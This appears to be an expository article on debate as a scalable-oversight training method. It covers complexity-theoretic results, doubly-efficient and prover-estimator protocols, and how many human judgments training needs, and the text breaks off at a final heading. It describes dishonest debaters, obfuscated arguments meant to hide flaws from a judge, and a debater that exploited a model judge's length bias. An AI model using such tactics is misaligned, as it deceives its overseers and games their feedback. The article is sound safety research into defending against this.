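# Debate training as a learning problem: how many judgments it takes to learn honest strategies

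## Debate as a training method, and the costs to be counted

Debate training is a proposed method for training AI models on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue about an answer, a judge reads the argument and declares a winner, and training adjusts both models to win more often. The judge may be a person or another, usually weaker, model. Supporters hope that a judge who could not work out the answer alone can still see which debater has the better case, since each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method is part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to AI systems when their supervisors lack the skill or time to check their work.

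A person needs minutes or hours to give a verdict on a debate, and a model judge needs computation and makes errors of its own. Theorists have mostly asked which questions a judge could settle if both debaters argued perfectly. There is less work on how many verdicts it takes to train two models to argue anything like that well, and that work is more recent.

### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum.

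"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments instead of covering all the merits of every destination. A debater who leaves that path loses, as Alice would if she suddenly proposed Hawaii. One path can stand for the whole tree only if both debaters chose their strongest move at every turn. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play a single game of Go learns something about which of them is stronger, even though the amateur can't judge the individual moves.

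Debate training uses self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs, in which a model plays against a copy of itself and learns from the results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version. One language model plays both roles under different prompts, first writing a solution to a mathematics problem as the solver and then attacking it as the critic. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change the best strategies.

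### Why a weak judge might be enough

The 2018 case for debate rests on an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. In the analogy, an algorithm H takes the place of the human judge, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The aim is to find out what H can decide as the debate gets longer.

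With no debaters, H has to answer by itself, and it can handle only the class P, the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm solves directly. Now let Alice supply one message in support of "yes". The answer is yes if some message exists that makes H accept, which gives the class NP: problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Add Bob, who argues for "no", and Alice needs a message that H accepts whatever Bob replies. For a debate of four messages about a question q, the condition for "yes" is

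∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ : H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = yes.

In other words, Alice has an opening such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a follow-up such that, for every last message by Bob, the judge rules in her favour. Longer debates add more of these alternating quantifiers. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of messages can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, though no one has proved it.

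One of their illustrations is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The rules require her to say how many lie in each half, and she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The count for the lower half is right, so Bob points to the upper half. She splits again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to 12 to 15, then to 14 and 15, and finally to 15 itself, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge only has to check some sums and test whether 15 is prime, which it isn't, because it is three times five. Doubling the range requires only one more split, so a hundred splits would cover 2¹⁰⁰ numbers.

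The judge has little work to do in this debate, but Bob must know the true count to point at the right half. For numbers of n bits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly the square root of 2ⁿ steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) objected that the original scheme may require the honest side to carry out an exponential amount of computation. They designed protocols, for a narrower range of problems, in which the honest side needs only polynomial time.

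### From a winning strategy to a trained one

Making honest play affordable still leaves the models to discover it. The quantifiers establish that a winning strategy exists. Training starts from models that lack it and has little to go on except verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, state plainly that the existence of a winning strategy does not imply that anyone can find it. By their account the literature has worked on how to check that a trained model computes the right answers and has largely ignored how the model comes to learn them. (In their own model the debaters do not even know the rule by which the judge decides.)

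This criticism is fair for most of the theory, though the 2018 paper did raise the problem. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play should converge to optimal play, and they described one way it might not. After both debaters learn to be honest, they have no lies to refute and forget how to refute them, so a debater that returns to lying wins for a while. They also conceded that nobody will reach exactly optimal play, and that they hoped nearly optimal play would be honest but had no solid argument that it would.

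*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained research assistant. Two of its claims, which it keeps separate, are that training has come close to an equilibrium of the game and that, close to equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases. A proof about the protocol can support the second claim but not the first. For the first, the developer needs evidence that the models are not missing strategies that would have earned more reward, and Buhl and colleagues write that they do not currently know how to get it.

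### Equilibrium, regret and the oracle

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each play the three moves at random with equal probability are in equilibrium. Training only gets close to an equilibrium, so the theory uses the ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. If neither Alice nor Bob could raise their own debate win rate by more than two percentage points by switching strategy alone, their strategies form a 0.02-equilibrium.

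Debate protocols differ in how hard their equilibria are to learn. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) contrast two kinds of guarantee. Under some protocols honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best policy whatever the opponent does. Others offer a Stackelberg guarantee, under which Bob has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy of Alice's, but the reply may depend on her strategy in a complicated way. Li and colleagues say that training towards dominant strategies is much more stable in practice. That is plausible, since a dominant strategy remains best even as the opponent's strategy changes during training, but the paper's results are theorems and don't test this claim.

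Regret measures how much worse a learner did over a run than a fixed standard, usually the best single strategy in hindsight. If Alice won 60 debates out of 100, and the best single strategy would have won 75 against the same play by Bob, her regret is 15. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) restates a standard result that connects regret to equilibrium. The two players' total regret, divided by the number of games, equals the sum of what each player could still gain by deviating from their average strategy. With regrets of 30 and 20 after 1,000 debates, the average strategies form a 0.05-equilibrium. This guarantee applies to strategies averaged over the entire run, but a developer would normally keep the last version of the model.

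Sample complexity is the number of examples, games or judgments that a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. If a method needs 5,000 debates to produce a 0.05-equilibrium with probability 99 per cent, its sample complexity at those settings is 5,000.

The last term is the human-judgment oracle, a formal stand-in for the human. It is a black box that takes a question and returns one bit. For example, given the question "Does this clause require the tenant to repair the roof?", it returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. "Black box" means that a protocol may use the answers but may not rely on any assumption about how the human arrives at them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow a random oracle, which can answer the same question differently at different times, as people can.

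Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the number of human judgments needed for training equals the number of queries the judge makes to the oracle. The debaters query the oracle too, but the answers they get stand for a trained model's predictions of what a human would say, so only the judge's queries go to real people. This count is correct for each debate, but it leaves open how many debates the training will take.

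### Four quantities that go by similar names

A claim that debate needs "few judgments" can refer to any of four things.

The narrowest measure is the number of judgments within one debate. The 2018 game has only one, the final verdict, while other protocols may put several questions to the human before a debate is over. Even this measure can use different units. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of the transcript that the judge must inspect, which measures reading rather than questions put to a person.

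The total number of human judgments also depends on how many judged debates the models need to learn a good strategy, which is a sample complexity. In an invented example, a protocol requires 3 judgments per debate and the models need 20,000 debates. That makes 60,000 judgments, or 2,000 hours at two minutes each. A better protocol that requires one judgment per debate reduces the total to 20,000. But if the developer wants an ε half as large, and the number of debates needed grows as 1/ε², as it does for the methods of Bai and colleagues, the models need 80,000 debates. At 3 judgments each, that makes 240,000 judgments. A theorem that fixes the number of judgments per debate does not reduce the number of debates needed.

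Developers can also use human judgments to train a model judge. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short and proposed training a model to predict the human's verdicts. They argued that this model needs less data than the debaters because judging a debate is easier than conducting one, an assumption the whole method already depends on. If people judge 2,000 of the 20,000 debates and a model trained on those verdicts judges the rest, the number of human judgments falls from 60,000 to 6,000. The debaters still need all 20,000 debates, and in most of them they now face a model judge whose errors they can learn to exploit. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the model judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost all problems until the researchers imposed a word limit. Taking eight votes from one model reduces its noise but does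 not remove this kind of bias.

Finally, training needs enough distinct questions for the models to cope with new ones. The 20,000 debates might cover 20,000 questions once each, or 200 questions a hundred times each. Both cost the same, but models trained on only 200 questions could argue all of them very well and still fail on a new one. Kenton and colleagues hold back half their problems to test for this. In the 2018 paper's small image experiment, the debaters searched each game afresh and did not learn from one question to another.

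### A four-message debate

A toy game makes it possible to put numbers on these quantities. Two debaters argue the same yes/no question again and again, Alice for yes and Bob for no. They take turns, Alice first, and each sends two messages. Each message is chosen from a menu of ten, and both debaters see everything said so far. The judge then gives one verdict on the finished transcript, and the winner scores 1 and the loser 0. The same transcript always gets the same verdict, but at the start neither debater knows which transcripts win. The judge is good enough that the side with the correct answer wins if both debaters play as well as possible.

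The game has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible transcripts. Alice can face 101 positions, one at her first turn and 100 at her second (one for each combination of her first message and Bob's reply). Bob can face 1,010 positions, 10 at his first turn and 1,000 at his second.

Suppose the correct answer is yes. Alice's winning strategy then consists of only eleven choices, an opening and one follow-up for each of Bob's ten replies. Bob's moves against it can lead to 100 different transcripts, and the judge rules for Alice on every one. If both debaters already play perfectly, one verdict settles the question. An observer who only suspected that Alice's eleven choices were the right ones would need all 100 verdicts to be certain, if nothing else were known about the judge. Debaters who could learn only by filling in the whole table would need 10,000 verdicts.

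Nobody could fill in the table for debates in real sentences, because there are too many possible messages. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at 2ⁿ for a response of length n, where n can be in the hundreds or thousands.

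## How many human judgments one debate needs

A very long argument can need very few human judgments, because two opponents can narrow their disagreement to a single step before anyone consults a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this idea in their 2023 protocols for doubly-efficient debate, so named because the honest debater does little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the verifier does far less. Their motivating example is a language model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but nobody can afford to pay an expert to read an entire contract for each training label.

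### Checking one step

In this model the judge has two parts, a verifier and a human-judgment oracle. The verifier is a fixed set of rules that a program could apply, and it queries the oracle when a step depends on human opinion. Each problem comes with instructions for solving it, such as "ask of each clause in the lease whether it is fair to the tenant, and approve the lease if all of them are". Carrying out the instructions takes T steps, some of which are questions to a human.

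Alice claims that the instructions lead to "yes". She writes out the result of every step, predicting the human's answer wherever a step calls for one. Bob then names one step he thinks is false, along with the earlier lines it depends on. The verifier reads only that step and those lines. If the step is logic or arithmetic, the verifier checks it without the human. Otherwise, it asks the human once. Alice wins if the step is right, and otherwise Bob wins.

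Suppose the lease has 400 clauses and clause 212 is unfair. Someone who followed the instructions directly would have to make as many as 400 judgments. In the debate, Bob points to clause 212, so the human makes only one judgment.

The proof is short. If the true answer is yes, Alice can write a correct record, and no challenge to it succeeds. If the true answer is no, any record that ends in "yes" has a first wrong line, which doesn't follow from the correct lines before it. Bob finds that line by carrying out the instructions himself. For a problem that takes T steps, with questions of length l to the human, the theorem says that the honest debaters run in O(T log T) time and the verifier in O(l log T) time, where O(·) hides a constant factor. The debate needs at most one human judgment, however large T is. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

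Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this arrangement debate with cross-examination. The verifier may read selected parts of the record, and all parties may question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. With a language model, a developer can get a separate copy by calling the same model again without the earlier messages. A version without cross-examination works like the prime-counting debate. Alice states where the computation stands at its halfway point, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one step remains. A million steps take about 20 rounds. The verifier has to read a full description of the computation's state from every round, but it still consults the human at most once. Cross-examination therefore reduces how much the verifier reads but doesn't change the number of human judgments. That number also stays the same if Alice has to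 propose the solution herself, for instance by drafting the lease and justifying each clause.

Without Bob, the verifier needs more human judgments. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two debating models will have equal abilities or that one of them will be truthful, and they study a single prover facing the verifier. They cite a proof that no such method can work efficiently for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every human answer being right, a verifier without Bob to point out a false answer has to check them all. They show that a single prover is enough when the result would stay the same if a small fraction ε of the answers changed. In one of their protocols, the prover commits to all the answers in advance and the verifier spot-checks about 1/ε of them. For a result that tolerates 1 per cent of wrong answers, the verifier needs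 about 100 judgments, compared with one if a competent Bob takes part.

### When people disagree

So far the oracle has always given the same answer to the same question. A random oracle can give different answers, because each judgment comes from a person picked at random. Alice now has to state the probability of a "yes" at each step, and she can lie by small amounts.

Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, a different reader checks each one, and the contract is rejected if any reader objects. Suppose also that no reader would object, so the true chance of rejection is zero. Alice wants a rejection, so she claims that each clause has a 0.1 per cent chance of drawing an objection. Each claim is wrong by only 1/T, where T is the number of clauses. But if her claims stand, the chance of getting through all 1,000 clauses without an objection is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the contract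 is rejected 63 per cent of the time. Bob can't easily refute any one claim, because it would take thousands of readers of a single clause to tell 0.1 per cent from zero.

To limit this kind of damage, the theorem requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. If M is the computation and O is the human oracle, then for every question x and every other oracle O′,

|P[M says yes to x using O] − P[M says yes to x using O′]| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ in the chance of "yes" to any one query).

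In other words, if Alice misstates every probability by at most δ, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than Kδ. This is true of any T-step computation if K is about T. The contract rule needs a K about that large, because for very small δ the chance of rejection grows by almost 1,000δ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the similar example of asking whether an odd number of people in a population would answer "yes", where changing one answer flips the result.

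The protocol goes through the T steps in order.

1. Alice states a probability p that the next bit of the record is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
2. Each side contributes a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two and drops the whole part, so 0.70 and 0.55 give 0.25. If either number is truly random, so is the result, and neither side can rig the draw alone.
3. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
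4. Bob either accepts the step, and the debate moves on, or stops the debate.
5. If Bob stops it, the verifier collects r human answers to the disputed question and compares the share of "yes" with p. Bob wins if they differ by 1/(4d) or more. Otherwise Alice wins.
6. If Bob never stops the debate, its last bit is the verdict.

Here d is 150K, rounded up, and r is 192 × d² × ln 100. Bob has only one challenge, and he loses the debate if it fails, so the verifier never checks more than one disputed step.

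In one of the paper's examples, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, Alice has to decide whether one study has a clear methodological flaw. She estimates a 75 per cent chance that a human would say it does. If Bob objects, human raters answer the question, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

### A small K and a large one

The number of human answers grows as K² because the verifier must detect errors of about 1/K, and the number of answers needed to detect an error grows with the inverse square of its size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the protocol saves judgments only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. On their conference slides, they leave out K and state the theorem with a constant number of human queries, which is correct only if K stays fixed as the computation gets longer.

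K is small if the contract rule is replaced with an average. A reader judges each of the 1,000 clauses, and the final answer is "yes" with a probability equal to the share of clauses approved. If every probability is off by at most 0.1 points, the average is also off by at most 0.1 points, so K is about 1 for a contract of any length. The formula then gives d = 150 and r of about 20 million. This r doesn't grow with the length of the contract, but it means collecting 20 million human answers about one clause, when running the whole procedure directly takes only 1,000 answers. With these constants, debate needs fewer human judgments than the direct method only if the computation has more than 20 million steps.

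The proof isn't optimized for small constants, and a tighter analysis could probably reduce them a lot. With K = 1, errors of five percentage points at every step change the final probability by less than five points, and a poll of several thousand people is enough to distinguish an honest estimate from one that is five points off. That would still be a lot of judgments for a single training debate.

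Under the original rule, which rejects the contract after any objection, K is 1,000. Then d is 150,000 and r is about 20 trillion, compared with 1,000 judgments for the direct method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own motivating example, a contract in which every passage must be right, is this fragile, yet they argue that such a computation is hardly worth doing accurately because nobody ever knows human opinion without small errors. Adding redundancy can often repair the instructions. If the contract fails only when a majority of 25 readers object to the same clause, claims wrong by 0.1 points have practically no effect, and K is about 4. The direct method then takes 25,000 judgments instead of 1,000.

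The guarantee is also weaker than in the deterministic case, with the honest side winning at least 60 per cent of debates instead of all of them. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this figure, but reaching 99 per cent takes about 130 independent debates, each of which may need its own poll.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, that the protocol is correct. Its constants differ from those in the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers to trust the formal ones when in doubt. Irving (2023) called the paper "just a baby step" in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, the forum post announcing the formalization.

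A formal proof can't show that the assumptions fit real debates. One assumption is that the problem has a step-by-step solution that people could check if they had unlimited patience. Another is that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately. At K = 1, an honest Alice in the proof estimates each probability to within about 0.08 percentage points. The human answers must also be right on average, because a poll of any size reproduces a mistake that most people share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave shared human bias to future work, along with arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a later protocol aimed at such arguments.

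### One debate and the whole of training

The theorems concern one debate on one question, so they don't support Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that training can scale to arbitrarily complex computations with a bounded number of judgments. They draw that conclusion from these bounds by equating the human judgments needed for training with the verifier's queries.

The version published at a machine learning conference in 2024 keeps the claim and adds two qualifications. It now says "only a bounded amount of human feedback is required per debate", and that an honest model should result "if training succeeds". The words "per debate" make the statement correct, but the number of debates may depend on T even though the number of queries in each one doesn't.

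Suppose Alice's record has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and Bob doesn't yet know how to look for errors. If he picks a step at random in each debate, he needs 1,000 debates on average to win his first. With a million steps, he needs a million. Each debate needs at most one human judgment, as the theorem guarantees, but the total grows in proportion to T. A pretrained model would search for errors more cleverly, and it could learn from its own predictions of human answers instead of asking people. How much that helps is an empirical question, and there is a separate theory of how many games it takes to learn a strategy.

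The paper's bound is a maximum, and some debates need fewer judgments. A challenge to a step of arithmetic uses no human time, and in the stochastic protocol neither does a debate that Bob lets run to the end. But the count excludes the human data from which the debaters learned to predict people's answers.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

"Debate is efficient with your time" (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits that a verifier must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well. The verifier can choose each bit based on the ones it has already read. The transcript can be any length, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

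The main upper bound again comes from cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of two-input logic gates computes the answer. Alice, who argues that the output is 0, writes down the value of every gate. Bob either points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs or points to the output gate if Alice has given it the value 1. The verifier reads log₂(size) bits to identify the gate Bob chose, then three more bits for the value Alice gave that gate and the values of its two inputs, for a total of log₂(size) + 3. For a circuit with 2²⁰ (about a million) gates, that is 23 bits.

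A circuit for "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃" has two gates. With inputs 1, 1 and 0, the correct output is 1, so Alice, who argues for 0, is wrong. If she gives the "and" gate the value 0, Bob points to it, because its inputs are both 1. If she gives it the correct value but sets the "or" gate to 0, Bob points to the "or" gate. If she computes both correctly, the output is 1 and she has conceded.

The lower bound follows from counting. A verifier that reads q bits, choosing each based on what it has already read, can reach fewer than 2^q different positions over all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of n input bits, the verifier must be able to reach all of them, so q must be at least log₂ n. For example, to decide whether a string of 2²⁰ bits contains an odd number of ones, the verifier must read at least 20 bits, and with cross-examination 23 are enough. Without a debate, it would have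 to read the whole string. Narrowing such gaps in general looks very hard. A proof that an explicit problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that the problem requires circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound known for any explicit problem is about 5n.

The central theorem is that debates whose verifier reads only O(log n) bits can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that is the same for all inputs of a given size. In one direction, the proof starts from the 2018 debate game, whose judge runs in polynomial time and may read the whole transcript. Alice now also writes out the judge's computation, Bob points to one faulty gate in it, and the new verifier checks only that gate. In the other direction, a verifier that reads only O(log n) bits can reach only polynomially many positions in the transcript, so the debaters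 can drop the rounds it never reads, and the hint can list everything the verifier would do.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude from this that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That understates the number for harder problems, because O(log n) hides a factor that depends on the problem. If the circuit to be checked has n² gates instead of n, the same method needs 43 bits, which is still small.

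Letting the verifier toss coins barely reduces the number of bits it must read. The answer can depend on each input bit, so for every position there are two inputs that differ only there and have opposite answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one transcript that fits both inputs by letting each side argue honestly for the input on which it is right. The verifier can then distinguish the two inputs only by reading the bit where they differ. A verifier that reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits misses that bit for most positions and errs more than a third of the time. For a million input bits, coin tosses could therefore lower the minimum from 20 bits to no fewer than 17. A second theorem shows that a verifier without coins needs at most log₂(2k + n) + 10 bits more than one with them, where 2k is the length of the transcript.

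### Bits and minutes

The title of the 2026 paper implies savings in time, but the number of bits a judge reads is a poor measure of the time the judge spends. In the million-gate example, 20 of the 23 bits only state where to look, and a program could use them to show the judge the right place. The other three bits are the values at one gate. Since everyone knows the circuit, the program could check those too, so a problem of this kind needs no human judgment once Bob has spoken.

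Doubly-efficient debate has the opposite imbalance. "Does this study contain a clear methodological flaw?" counts as one query and returns one bit, but a specialist may need an hour with the paper to answer it. The verifier's running time includes the length l of the question, but neither model counts the time a person spends thinking about it. Both also leave out background the judge may need, such as definitions on page 3 of a contract that change the meaning of clause 212, unless the rules list those lines among the ones the step depends on.

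Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how the number of bits changes when the debaters have limited computing power, when the verifier is a language model whose workings they can't inspect, and when the protocol includes questions about human values. They also ask whether debates between real language models show logarithmic scaling at all. A developer budgeting for human time would need to count both the questions people answer and the amount they read, and estimate how long each takes.

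## Arguments that tolerate small errors need fewer judgments

Doubly-efficient debate needs very little human time, but Alice has to write out every step of her argument. For a large software project, she would have to write documentation that answers every plausible objection in advance. The debaters in the 2018 game avoid this work by expanding only the part they disagree about, but Bob has to know which part to dispute.

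### A flaw that neither side can find

An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with reasonable effort, even if both know it has one. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues retell her example about prime numbers. Let x be the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test shows x isn't prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. Alice nevertheless claims x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x.

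Exactly one of the ten claims is false. Bob can run the fast test, so he knows that Alice is wrong, but he can't tell which interval to dispute. If he picks any of the other nine, everything Alice says from then on is true and she wins. If he picks the false one, she divides its interval into ten again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that such arguments arose unplanned in earlier experiments, so debaters in training may well discover them.

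### A prover and an estimator

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, Alice, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true, given the answers to those before it, so he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. She gains the difference between the outcome and Bob's probability if she names the correct direction, and loses it if she names the wrong one. In the last round, the outcome is a human judgment. In earlier rounds, it comes from Bob's own estimates for the next set of sub-claims, so Alice gains when his estimates in one round contradict those in the round before.

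In the prime example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. Suppose, for simplicity, that a person could check an interval directly. Alice can't locate the flaw, so she can only pick an interval at random. If she says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. This averages to zero, as does saying "too high". She also misses a small opening reward, which she earns only if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's estimate for the original question. Bob has run the fast test and gives x a zero chance of being prime, so her answer of "prime" never matches.

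The rules also have to protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. The stakes rise by a large factor every round, so Alice gains more when Bob finally contradicts himself or the human than she lost in all the earlier rounds. Her argument also has to be stable, which in the main theorem means that if every sub-claim's probability changes by less than ε, the conclusion's probability changes by less than ε/2. A conclusion that depends on ten sub-claims all being true fails this test for the same reason as the contract that any single reader could reject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to the sensitivity checks in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

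Stability matters only for usefulness. Without it, an honest Alice may fail to win, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe making an unstable argument stable by replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. The number of pieces needed grows exponentially with the number of rounds. But this method makes safety depend on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check.

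### What the guarantee needs from training

By the theorem, for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, somewhat larger than she is, who keeps her average payoff low if she often answers wrongly. This is a Stackelberg guarantee, and in the matching equilibrium Alice is the leader, meaning that her strategy is fixed first. Bob's reply to any strategy must earn within α of his best possible payoff, and Alice's strategy must earn within α of her best possible payoff given how Bob replies. In every such equilibrium, Alice answers less than a fraction 4ε of the questions wrongly, provided that there is almost always a stable argument whose sub-claims she can answer and that α is below ε/(2n), where n is the length of the question in bits.

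With ε = 0.01 and questions of 1,000 bits, Alice is wrong on fewer than 4 per cent of questions. But this requires the players to be within 0.000005 of their best payoffs, and an honest Alice earns only about 0.001 per debate. The guarantee is also an average over the distribution of questions, so she could still always lie about some particular question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that training becomes practical because a useful signal appears after about n debates. If the full argument has nᶜ steps and Bob instead disputes sub-claims at random, he may need nᶜ debates to catch a single flaw. The reduction from nᶜ to n is large, but n doesn't include the further debates that the models need to learn from the signal.

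The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists by constructing one. He starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever some test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his estimates from the true answers by more than a small amount δ on average, the construction adjusts his estimates to reduce the difference. A standard regret bound limits the number of adjustments to about 2^q/δ², where q is the number of sub-claims in a round. But the procedure "cannot be run", as Brown-Cohen and colleagues say, because every adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has.

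The resulting Bob is also large in practice, because his size grows with 2^(2q). For ε = 0.1, the theorem needs a q of roughly 80 or more, which makes this factor larger than 10⁴⁸. Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's only in the sense that q stays fixed as the questions get longer.

For real training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against something close to his best reply. Bob's probabilities could come from repeated samples of a language model, or from the probability the model assigns to the words "true" and "false". The paper doesn't test this advice experimentally. It also suggests using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded, since the payoff falls below a known threshold if honest arguments are out of reach. This works only if Bob is well trained, because her payoff would also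 be high against a weak Bob.

### Objecting to sensitive arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which Bob states no probabilities and the debate's next step is chosen at random. Before the debate, all parties agree on a depth d, a sensitivity limit ρ, and a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote.

1. Alice answers the question.
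2. She splits her claim into q sub-claims and says whether each one is true. Under the combining rule, these answers must imply her claim.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses immediately.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice defends her answer to it in the same way.
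5. After d levels, a person judges the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

In Li and colleagues' example, Alice is an AI agent that has written a paper in quantitative social science and has to defend a modelling assumption. The parties agree to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject support it. Each sub-claim is that one of these papers is correct and supports the assumption. With 99 papers, at least 50 of the sub-claims must be true.

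Suppose she says that 66 of them support her. If the assumption is unsupported, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has a chance of at least 17/66, or about 1/4, of picking a false answer. But if she says that exactly 50 papers support her, a single false answer could overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the sensitivity limit, he can reject this argument without checking any.

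### Fractional block sensitivity

Sensitivity here has an exact definition, which Li and colleagues take from query complexity, the study of how many pieces of input an algorithm has to read. Let f be the combining rule and z Alice's list of answers. A set B of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in B, and no others, changes the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is the value of a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

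maximise Σ_B w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 for every sensitive block B, and for every sub-claim i the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

The sensitivity roughly counts the separate ways to overturn the conclusion. If the conclusion requires q sub-claims all to be true, each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself. Every block can have weight 1, so the sensitivity is q.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here it puts a weight t_i on each sub-claim:

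minimise Σ_i t_i, where t_i ≥ 0 for every sub-claim i, and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Bob solves the dual and draws sub-claim i with probability t_i divided by the total. In the example, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66 papers that Alice counts as support. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 therefore satisfies the constraints, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. No smaller total is possible, because equal weights on all sets of 17 papers reach the same value in the first program. Li and colleagues use fractions instead of whole papers. Alice claims two thirds of all papers as support, and at least one sixth of all papers must be false support, so Bob's chance of drawing one of these is at least 1/4 and ρ is 4.

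The same reasoning covers any combining rule. If Alice's claim is false and her argument passes the sensitivity check, correcting all her false answers would reverse the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend that false answer, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After d levels, the probability that the human judges a false answer from Alice is at least 1/ρ^d.

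At depth 3 with ρ = 4, this probability is at least 1 in 64 (4³). The complete tree of sub-claims has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. Li and colleagues show that about ρ^d log n runs of the protocol catch a false answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the question length n grows. In this example, 293 runs, each requiring one human judgment, catch it with 99 per cent probability. The number of runs still grows exponentially with depth and is in the millions at depth 10.

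This count assumes that people make no random errors, because Alice has to win all 293 runs. If people give the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, an honest Alice loses at least one run about 95 per cent of the time. The sensitivity limit makes the conclusion robust to errors in Alice's answers, but a single human error at a leaf makes her lose the debate. A developer could ask several people each question, or compare the share of lost runs with the known rate of human error, but both would require more judgments.

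### A limit for every black-box protocol

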